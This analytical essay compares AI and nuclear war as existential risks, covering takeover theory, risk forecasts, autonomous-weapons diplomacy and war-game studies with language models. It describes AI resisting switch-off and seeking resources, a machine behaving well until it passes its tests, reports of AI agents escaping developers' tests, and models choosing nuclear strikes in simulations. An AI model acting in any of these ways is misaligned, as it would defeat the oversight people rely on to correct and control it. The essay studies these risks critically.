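Nobody has built a machine of this kind, and copying at that rate would soon use up the available materials and energy. Joy also exaggerated when he wrote that knowledge would be enough, since someone who knows how to make a plague still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in it. A plague that a terrorist releases is a weapon, so this part of his argument belongs to the weapons-centred view, and only his runaway machines fit the autonomy-centred one. Joy gave people a reason to think that nuclear weapons were no longer the worst danger, but he did not show that autonomous machines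 had taken their place.

### Killing 99 per cent of people or all of them

Philosophers had meanwhile changed how they measured a disaster. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most readers to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and the earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years.

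Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, later estimated how many people could live in that future. If a billion people can live on the earth at a time, for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> more lives. The eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that. Bostrom introduced the category of existential risk in a 2002 paper, and it covers the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. He wrote that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not qualify, because humanity would recover from it.

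Nuclear war ranks lower by this measure because some people would probably survive even a very large one. The missiles would fall mostly on the northern hemisphere, and once they had exploded they could do nothing more to the survivors. A hostile machine could keep looking for survivors, or could leave people alive but permanently powerless, which would also be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

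The new yardstick alone did not put AI first. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom listed the ways in which humanity might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. He said he meant the order to provoke discussion. For AI to move up, people also had to come to think an AI disaster more likely.

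### From speculation to a theory of machine motives

Over the next twelve years, a small group of researchers tried to show why a superintelligent machine would be dangerous even if nobody had made it hostile. One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Burden and colleagues note that the institute first aimed to build safe advanced AI and only later turned to the dangers.

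Bostrom argued that a machine with any level of intelligence can have any goal. Samuel's checkers program, for example, could learn to lose its pieces as skilfully as it learned to keep them. Bostrom's own example was a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns the earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Limiting the goal to a million paperclips may not help, because the machine can never be certain of its count and might use the whole planet to recheck it.

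Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, added that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same things, because a machine will achieve its goal better, whatever it is, if it stays switched on and has more resources. Ashby had imagined in 1948 that his machine would start to favour its own supplies of power and tubes. Omohundro's theory explains why a machine might do this without being selfish.

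An off switch is also harder to design than it seems. Suppose that finishing a job is worth 10 points to a machine. If being switched off is worth 0, the machine has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch. If being switched off is worth 20, the machine has a reason to misbehave until somebody presses it. Nate Soares and colleagues found that making the two outcomes worth the same also has a fault, because a machine that is indifferent to the switch may take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

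Bostrom collected these arguments in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). By then, large neural networks had begun to succeed at tasks that had defeated earlier programs, so advanced machines seemed less remote. The theory still assumed that such a machine would act consistently to get the highest score for some goal, although people are intelligent and often don't act that way. Burden and colleagues question this assumption.

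### Ord's estimates

By 2020, at least one prominent book had reversed the earlier ranking and placed AI above nuclear war. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values.

Ord's figure for nuclear war is low because killing everyone would be difficult, not because he thought such a war unlikely. The gravest threat to survivors would be a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight and harvests fail, but he thought people in places such as New Zealand would probably survive it. He also counted war between great powers as a risk factor, because it could make other disasters more likely, for instance by hurrying governments into building dangerous weapons or AI. The figure of 1 in 1,000 therefore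 leaves out part of the danger from nuclear rivalry.

For AI, Ord started from his reading of what researchers in the field expected overall, which was about an even chance that machines able to outperform people at almost every task would be built within the century. His estimate of 1 in 10 then implies a chance of about 1 in 5 that such machines, once built, would destroy humanity's future. He based that figure on the arguments about goals and control, and no statistics exist to confirm it. If the chance were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 5, his estimate for AI would fall to 1 in 200, still five times his estimate for nuclear war.

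The same pattern had appeared in 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks to estimate the dangers up to 2100. The median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that nuclear wars would kill a billion people and a 5 per cent chance that superintelligent AI would. For extinction, the medians were 1 per cent for nuclear war and 5 per cent for AI.

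### The forecasting tournament of 2022

People who attend a conference on catastrophe may be unusually worried about it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a broader test from June to October 2022, with 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They worked in teams, could earn money for good arguments, and gave separate estimates for catastrophe and extinction. These are the superforecasters' medians for the period to 2100:

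| Outcome | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 4% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Extinctions per catastrophe | about 1 in 54 | about 1 in 6 |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. They ranked AI higher for extinction because they expected people to survive almost any nuclear war, but were much less sure that people would survive an AI catastrophe (last row, derived from the other two).

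The figures also show how much the ranking depends on whose lives count. The first row below gives each outcome's probability multiplied by its deaths, assuming that a catastrophe short of extinction kills 10 per cent of humanity, or 800 million people. The second row assumes 30 per cent, and the third counts only the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives that extinction would prevent.

| Expected loss | Nuclear weapons | AI |
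|---|---|---|
| Living people, if a lesser catastrophe kills 800 million | 37 million | 44 million |
| Living people, if a lesser catastrophe kills 2.4 billion | 100 million | 72 million |
| Future lives | 7.4 trillion | 38 trillion |

If only living people count, nuclear weapons rank first only if a lesser catastrophe kills more than about 1.1 billion people. If future lives count equally, AI ranks first by five to one, and deaths among living people hardly affect the result.

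Anyone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing can reject the third row, and many philosophers do. A practical objection is that guesswork decides the ranking in that row. When 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, adding one in a million to the probability of extinction adds 10 billion expected deaths, more than the world's population, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely. But someone who gives less weight to future lives can still think extinction by AI is a serious danger, since it accounts for about 30 million of the expected deaths of living people in each of the first two rows.

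### How much are the estimates worth?

The specialists gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction than the superforecasters. The experts on nuclear weapons put the risk from those weapons at 0.55 per cent, and the experts on AI put the risk from AI at 3 per cent. Because each group judged the danger it had studied, these figures are a poor guide to which danger is greater. The experts were also not a random sample. About 42 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long regarded AI as a leading danger.

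Even for nuclear weapons, the forecasters had little historical evidence. Most counted no past nuclear catastrophes, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Some then used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut by which an event that has not happened in *n* years probably has a yearly chance below 3/*n*. For 77 years, that limit is 3.9 per cent a year, or about 95 per cent by 2100. The record is therefore compatible with a risk anywhere from near zero to near certainty. The forecasters also disagreed about whether even a world war would cause a nuclear winter. Earlier estimates that the institute collected for comparable outcomes differed 300-fold, from 0.005 to 1.58 per cent.

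How a question is asked can matter even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. In a discussion under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one of its employees said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Nobody had tested this on either group.

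Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the results for 38 of the short-range questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

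That matters because the superforecasters' low estimate for AI depended partly on how soon they expected powerful machines. In a follow-up survey, their median estimate for extinction by AI this century rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent if they assumed that machines able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. So the superforecasters probably put the risk from AI too low by their own reasoning, but this does not make the experts' 3 per cent right. The institute found the two groups about equally accurate over all the questions, and the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest.

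Participants also divided imaginary budgets between the dangers. With an extra $10,000 to spend, both groups gave the largest share to AI. When the superforecasters had $50 billion for a world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers, they in the end gave the most to nuclear weapons. This suggests that they favoured AI in the first case partly because others were neglecting it. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* gives neglect as one reason why the charity, which puts AI and pandemics at the top of its list of the most pressing problems, ranks problems differently from the public. Readers can easily mistake a ranking of where to spend extra money for a ranking of dangers.

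### The 2023 statement and later surveys

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not rank these dangers, so people who disagreed about the order could all sign it. It shows that many leading researchers took the danger from AI seriously, but does not show whether they ranked it above nuclear war.

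According to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 per cent of Americans supported the statement and 26 per cent did not. The opponents' most common reason was that other problems, especially climate change, were more important.

Yet the public never adopted the new ranking. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55 per cent chose nuclear war and about 17 per cent chose AI or robots (Rethink Priorities, 2024). Nuclear war was again chosen by 55 per cent when YouGov repeated the question in August 2025. When people could name only one cause, nuclear war's lead over AI was about ten to one instead of about three to one, with 42 per cent naming nuclear war and 4 per cent AI in Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*.

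Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken in May and June. Of these, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Some of that 27 per cent may have been expressing general unease, since people who really expected extinction would presumably treat it as an important issue.

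Newer surveys of specialists have mostly covered one danger at a time. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports estimates by 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent. The two 5 per cent figures cannot be compared, because 10 million deaths are about an eighth of 1 per cent of humanity, far short of extinction.

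### Superintelligence or normal technology?

In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange" and should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop the training of dangerous systems. He and Soares gave the full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how engineers make modern AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody chooses or understands what aims it develops. They compare this with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception. They argue that a superintelligent machine would probably have equally strange aims, few of which would be best served by keeping eight billion people alive. People use land and energy that the machine could use,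 and they might build a rival. The machine would win any conflict, perhaps by means that people could not foresee.

The last step in the argument is that engineers would get only one try. When a weak system fails, they can correct it. But they cannot know whether their methods work on a machine strong enough to defeat its makers until such a machine exists, and if the methods fail then, nobody will be left to improve them. Parnas had made a similar argument about missile defence, which nobody could test without a nuclear war.

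Yudkowsky and Soares are much surer of their conclusion than their argument justifies. Four of its steps are that the machine would have strange aims, that it would have no reason to spare people, that it would win, and that people would get only one try. If each step is 90 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance that all four hold is 66 per cent. The second step seems the weakest to a sceptic, because engineers train today's systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, and some effects of that training might last. But even if each step were only 50 per cent likely, the result would be about 6 per cent, more than ten times the nuclear experts' estimate for extinction by nuclear weapons. To rank AI below nuclear war by the chance of extinction, a critic has to show that at least one step is very unlikely, or that nobody will build such a machine.

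In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and banks to adopt AI only as fast as they can make it safe and useful. They also argue that intelligence alone doesn't give a machine power, because it needs access and authority, which people can withhold or limit.

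They also answer the paperclip machine argument. A company will try a system on smaller jobs before trusting it with anything important, and a system that takes instructions absurdly literally will fail at those jobs. They therefore want governments to prepare to withstand many kinds of accidents and misuse. They oppose treating AI like nuclear material and confining it to a few owners, because a failure by one of those owners would then do more damage.

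This works well against a machine that is powerful and stupid, but less well against one that can tell it is being tested, because such a machine has a reason to behave until it passes. The argument from slow adoption also assumes that the danger begins when customers start to use a system, but in 2026 some AI agents escaped during their developers' own tests. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain how a clever program comes to control factories and armies, the step that Turing skipped in 1951.

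### Is nuclear war the only danger with evidence behind it?

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, dismissed the fear of AI altogether. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he called nuclear weapons "the only technology ever built that has the potential for existential catastrophe". He thought the films and novels of the nuclear age had taught people to expect catastrophe from science, and that they now expected it from AI. He listed earlier panics over disasters that didn't happen, including a magazine's 1964 announcement of an age of famine.

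Failed predictions are a good reason to be careful with new ones, but some of Lewis's examples support his argument less than he thinks. He cites a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million. That is roughly the number of deaths governments reported, but the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused nearly 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. A list of false alarms also doesn't show that the next alarm will be false, just as NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980 didn't prove that no missile would ever come.

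Lewis also uses "existential" differently from Bostrom. He means a war that would have killed hundreds of millions of people and destroyed whole economies, and he adds that the danger has fallen because governments have dismantled so many warheads. Most such wars would not meet Bostrom's definition. The record supports Lewis in treating nuclear war as the better-established danger, because nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities and no AI system has done anything comparable. But the claim that nuclear war could end humanity depends on models of nuclear winter, which nobody has tested either.

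## Are autonomous weapons a weapons problem or an autonomy problem?

Armies deliberately give autonomous weapons some control, whereas a superintelligent machine would have to find its own way to control weapons. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. It can do harm because its owner wants to kill people, which is a weapons problem, or because it attacks something its owner did not foresee, which is an autonomy problem.

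### Where a person can stand in the sequence

An attack has three steps. Sensors collect information about the surroundings, something or someone selects a target, and the weapon attacks it. A person can take part in different ways:

| Arrangement | Who selects the target | Who starts the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person | A person |
| Weapon that asks for approval | The machine proposes one | A person |
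| Supervised weapon | The machine | The machine, unless a person stops it |
| Unsupervised weapon | The machine | The machine |

Only the supervised and unsupervised weapons are autonomous. Their users still choose when to activate them, and perhaps the area and the type of target. But *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) points out that users may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Autonomous weapons do not need AI. A landmine is arguably one, since it "selects" whoever steps on it.

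The table can make human control look firmer than it is. Suppose one officer approves attacks for 20 drones, and each drone proposes a target every two minutes. The officer has six seconds for each decision. He is formally in charge of every attack but can hardly check any of them. Wiener described this problem with machines that work faster than their owners.

### A problem of law and responsibility

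The humanitarian case against autonomous weapons starts from the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Software may learn to recognise a tank, but judging whether civilian harm is proportionate also requires knowing what the attack is meant to achieve and how much that is worth at the moment.

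The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that using autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. If such a weapon commits what would be a war crime, the programmer may not have foreseen it, the commander may not have been able to prevent it, and punishing the machine would be pointless.

Sparrow's responsibility gap exists only when the commander had good reason to trust the weapon. A commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will do is at fault, much like someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park. Courts also deal with accidents in which nobody committed a crime, and a state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty.

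The military case for autonomy is a stronger objection. An enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, but a drone that finds its own target does not need the link. Autonomy also saves time. An anti-ship missile that appears 20 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 67 seconds, and several may arrive at once. The American Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can therefore detect and fire at incoming missiles by itself. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a robot has no fear or desire for revenge and can take the risk of holding its fire.

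Arkin's argument is plausible for soldiers who kill in panic. But it depends on tests that resemble real battles, and an enemy will try to create conditions the testers missed. Every copy of the weapon also has the same software mistakes. The case for autonomy is strongest against missiles over open sea, and much weaker in a town where fighters and civilians wear similar clothes.

According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons. One is unpredictable weapons, whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control. The other is weapons designed or used to attack people directly. The first ban addresses an autonomy problem, while the second would apply even to a weapon that did exactly what its owner wanted.

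### A weapon that needs no soldiers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has been most worried about weapons that do what they are told. He helped to organise an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with the dangers of technology, published in July 2015. Thousands of researchers signed it. The letter called autonomous weapons a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, and warned that they could become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It argued that because they need no rare materials, unlike nuclear weapons, factories could make them cheaply once the major powers had developed them, and they would reach terrorists and dictators. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

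Russell's main point, developed in later lectures, is that autonomy removes a limit on the size of an attack. A hundred thousand rifles need a hundred thousand people to fire them, and some of those people may refuse. In 1964, Mumford had noticed the same effect of automation. If small armed drones choose their own victims, a few people can launch as many as they can afford. An attacker can also select victims by age, sex or ethnic appearance and leave the city's buildings intact, which a nuclear weapon cannot do.

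Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and one in four kills someone. An attack with 100,000 of them would cost $100 million and kill 25,000 people, which would make the drones a weapon of mass destruction by any ordinary standard. To kill 10 per cent of humanity at the same rate, an attacker would need 3.2 billion drones and $3.2 trillion. Russell's argument therefore supports a fear of massacres much better than a fear of global catastrophe.

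Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped draft Pentagon policy on autonomy, criticised the idea in 2017, after Russell appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a short film about such an attack. Scharre pointed out that small drones have short ranges and weak explosives, and that defenders can use nets, walls and jammers. He also doubted that governments would mass-produce weapons for killing civilians and then let terrorists get hold of them. His reply is convincing for an attack on a prepared army but less so for one on civilians in a city without defences, and jamming works poorly against a drone that needs no radio link.

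### Is the campaign a distraction?

Some people who fear superintelligence think that a ban on autonomous drones would address the wrong danger. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine becomes dangerous to humanity when it can plan better than people, and a drone that recognises tanks cannot plan at all. A ban would give little protection against a superintelligent machine, which could use weapons that people control or persuade people to act for it. The ban might also lead voters to think that governments had dealt with dangerous AI.

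Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, answered this view in a 2020 essay on why people concerned with existential risk should care about autonomous weapons. He argued that a treaty would give governments practice in controlling AI, and that an arms race in military AI would make it harder to cooperate on more powerful systems.

The practice has so far mostly ended without agreement on binding rules. But the claim of distraction assumes that the two causes compete for the same people, and most of the diplomats and lawyers who work on weapons treaties would not otherwise be working on superintelligence. Recent alarm about general AI has also strengthened the campaign. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the ICRC called the matter urgent partly because AI systems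 had proved able to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them.

### Talks in Geneva and votes in New York

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

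Support for resolutions on autonomous weapons has been overwhelming in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass them. CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives the result of the first vote, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) gives the second, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the third. The 2026 figures come from Excélsior and are from a vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

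| Date | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The resolutions have gradually asked for more. The first requested a report on states' views, and the second, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), set up talks in New York open to every country. The resolution of October 2026 called for negotiations on rules. None of the resolutions is binding. The United States supported the first two but opposed the next two. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that many of the states that opposed or abstained in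 2024 were investing heavily in autonomous weapons. China abstained in 2025 and 2026, and says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text but had not settled whether it should be binding. Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiations on rules to limit machines that kill without human control. In October, the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted the work done within a year.

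The conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a treaty was still possible. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026), and ABC Color reports that Israel also resisted binding language.

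The experts may now draft a text, which they could not do before, but any member state can still refuse to make it law. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. ABC Color therefore overstates the outcome when it describes it as formal negotiations.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. They would not need Russia's consent, but Russia, the United States and China would probably not sign, since all three stayed out of both earlier treaties. A ban would also be hard to verify. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a remotely piloted drone may look the same after a software update lets it choose its own targets. Autonomy is also more useful to armies than the military rain-making that governments gave up in 1977.

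### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American companies build much of the software that autonomous weapons might use, so their contracts can also limit its use. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to seek contracts that allowed any lawful use, and in February he gave Anthropic a deadline to accept those terms.

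Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical for national defence, but said that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. He also pointed out that officials had threatened both to call the company a security risk and to force it to supply its product because it was essential to national security.

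The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to letting a company dictate operational decisions. Parnell's assurance is weaker than it sounds, because the department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not forbid them or require a person to approve each attack.

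On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. That night OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that allowed all lawful uses. According to the contract language OpenAI published, its system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control, though this clause adds little if the department can change its policy.

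Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March and received a provisional ruling from each. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the government's measures. She found that they appeared to punish the company for publicly criticising the government, and that Anthropic was likely to succeed in its claim that this violated its First Amendment right to free speech. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation the department had made under a separate law. The judges thought the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict outweighed the company's financial losses.

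The government had a good argument about authority. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and an army cannot depend on a supplier that might withdraw during an operation. That justifies buying from someone else, but not treating a company that sets conditions as a saboteur. About the weapons, Amodei and the department disagreed mainly over who should judge when a machine is reliable enough, and the supplier may know the machine's faults better than the buyer does.

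### Who decides to use nuclear weapons?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping addressed the most dangerous form of automation in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before, according to a White House transcript (2024). The official Chinese summary included a similar statement, as Dawn noted. The statement was a political promise, with no means of checking whether either side kept it.

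The promise made in Lima also covers only the last step, whereas the false alarms of 1960 to 1983 began in the warning systems. Without breaking it, both governments could use AI to filter the satellite data, estimate the chance that an attack was real and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might have little other information.

In December 2025 the General Assembly went further, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communication systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain and France all voted against, although the last three had said in 2022 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution's wider scope may partly explain their votes, since a government that accepts human control of the decision may not want the UN to tell it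 how to run its sensors and communications.

India, which has nuclear weapons, told the UN in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use them, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The US and Chinese governments had agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they wanted humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and did not want it to be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported both Bessent's statement and the account of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which said only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

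The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons but has a weaker basis than the 2024 promise. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is Trump's preferred term for superintelligence). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. The two governments would have to define a major military action, for example, and decide whether an officer with six seconds to approve a target counts as involved.

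At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, seventy-five states committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that the nine nuclear-armed countries had boycotted the conference.

### War games with language models

No government has said that it will let a language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, decide whether to fire a nuclear weapon, but some researchers have tested how such models behave in a crisis. "Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making", published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in January 2024, described an early experiment with five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, all now long out of date.

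Each simulation had eight fictional nations, all run by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Each simulation started with a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers ran each of these three scenarios ten times with each model, for a total of 150 simulations.

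The researchers scored every action by how much it escalated the conflict. De-escalation scored −2 points, a violent non-nuclear action 28 and a nuclear one 60. All five models tended to escalate, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. In the neutral scenario, where nobody had attacked anyone, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes were rare among the models that developers had trained to be helpful and harmless. A version of GPT-4 without that training was much more violent, and once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack.

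Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used newer models in "AI Arms and Influence" (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. The games simulated crises, including disputes over territory and resources and threats to a government's survival. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents that sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

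At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, mostly in limited strikes on the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none took any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and won none of them against the other models. When it knew which turn a game would end on, it escalated sharply as the deadline approached and won three-quarters of its games.

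The figure of 95 per cent may not apply to real crises, and this is a larger concern than chance. If the 21 games were independent samples, the true rate for games like these would probably be above 75 per cent. But Payne's ladder offered nuclear strikes as ordinary moves, and none of the players had family in the target area. Rivera and colleagues chose a scale on which one nuclear action scored only slightly more than two violent conventional ones, so Wiener's warning about the scoring of war games applies here too.

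The experiments therefore do not measure how likely an AI system is to start a nuclear war. They also do not show that models are more warlike than people, because no human leaders played the same games. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive and depended heavily on how the researchers set up the simulation.

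Simulations are more useful for comparing conditions and finding counterexamples. Payne's results refute the claim that training will always keep a model from choosing nuclear strikes, at least in a game. They also suggest that a model's peaceful behavior in a few tests is poor evidence of safety, which matters to any government planning to use a model for advice in a crisis. GPT-5.2 would have looked harmless if it had been tested only without a deadline.

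### Deterring AI projects with threats of sabotage

Weapons might also be used to control AI. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from racing to build a dominant AI system. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

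Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that a state has reason to fear a rival that is about to build a superintelligence, because the rival may gain the power to dominate everyone else, or may lose control of the machine and endanger everyone. They expected other states to sabotage such a project, which would be possible because large data centres are hard to hide or defend. Those states could begin by secretly corrupting the training, then launch cyberattacks on the power supply, and finally bomb the buildings. A state that expected this would have less reason to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the major powers were already in this position, and proposed making it more stable with clear warnings, data centres far from cities and eventually inspections.

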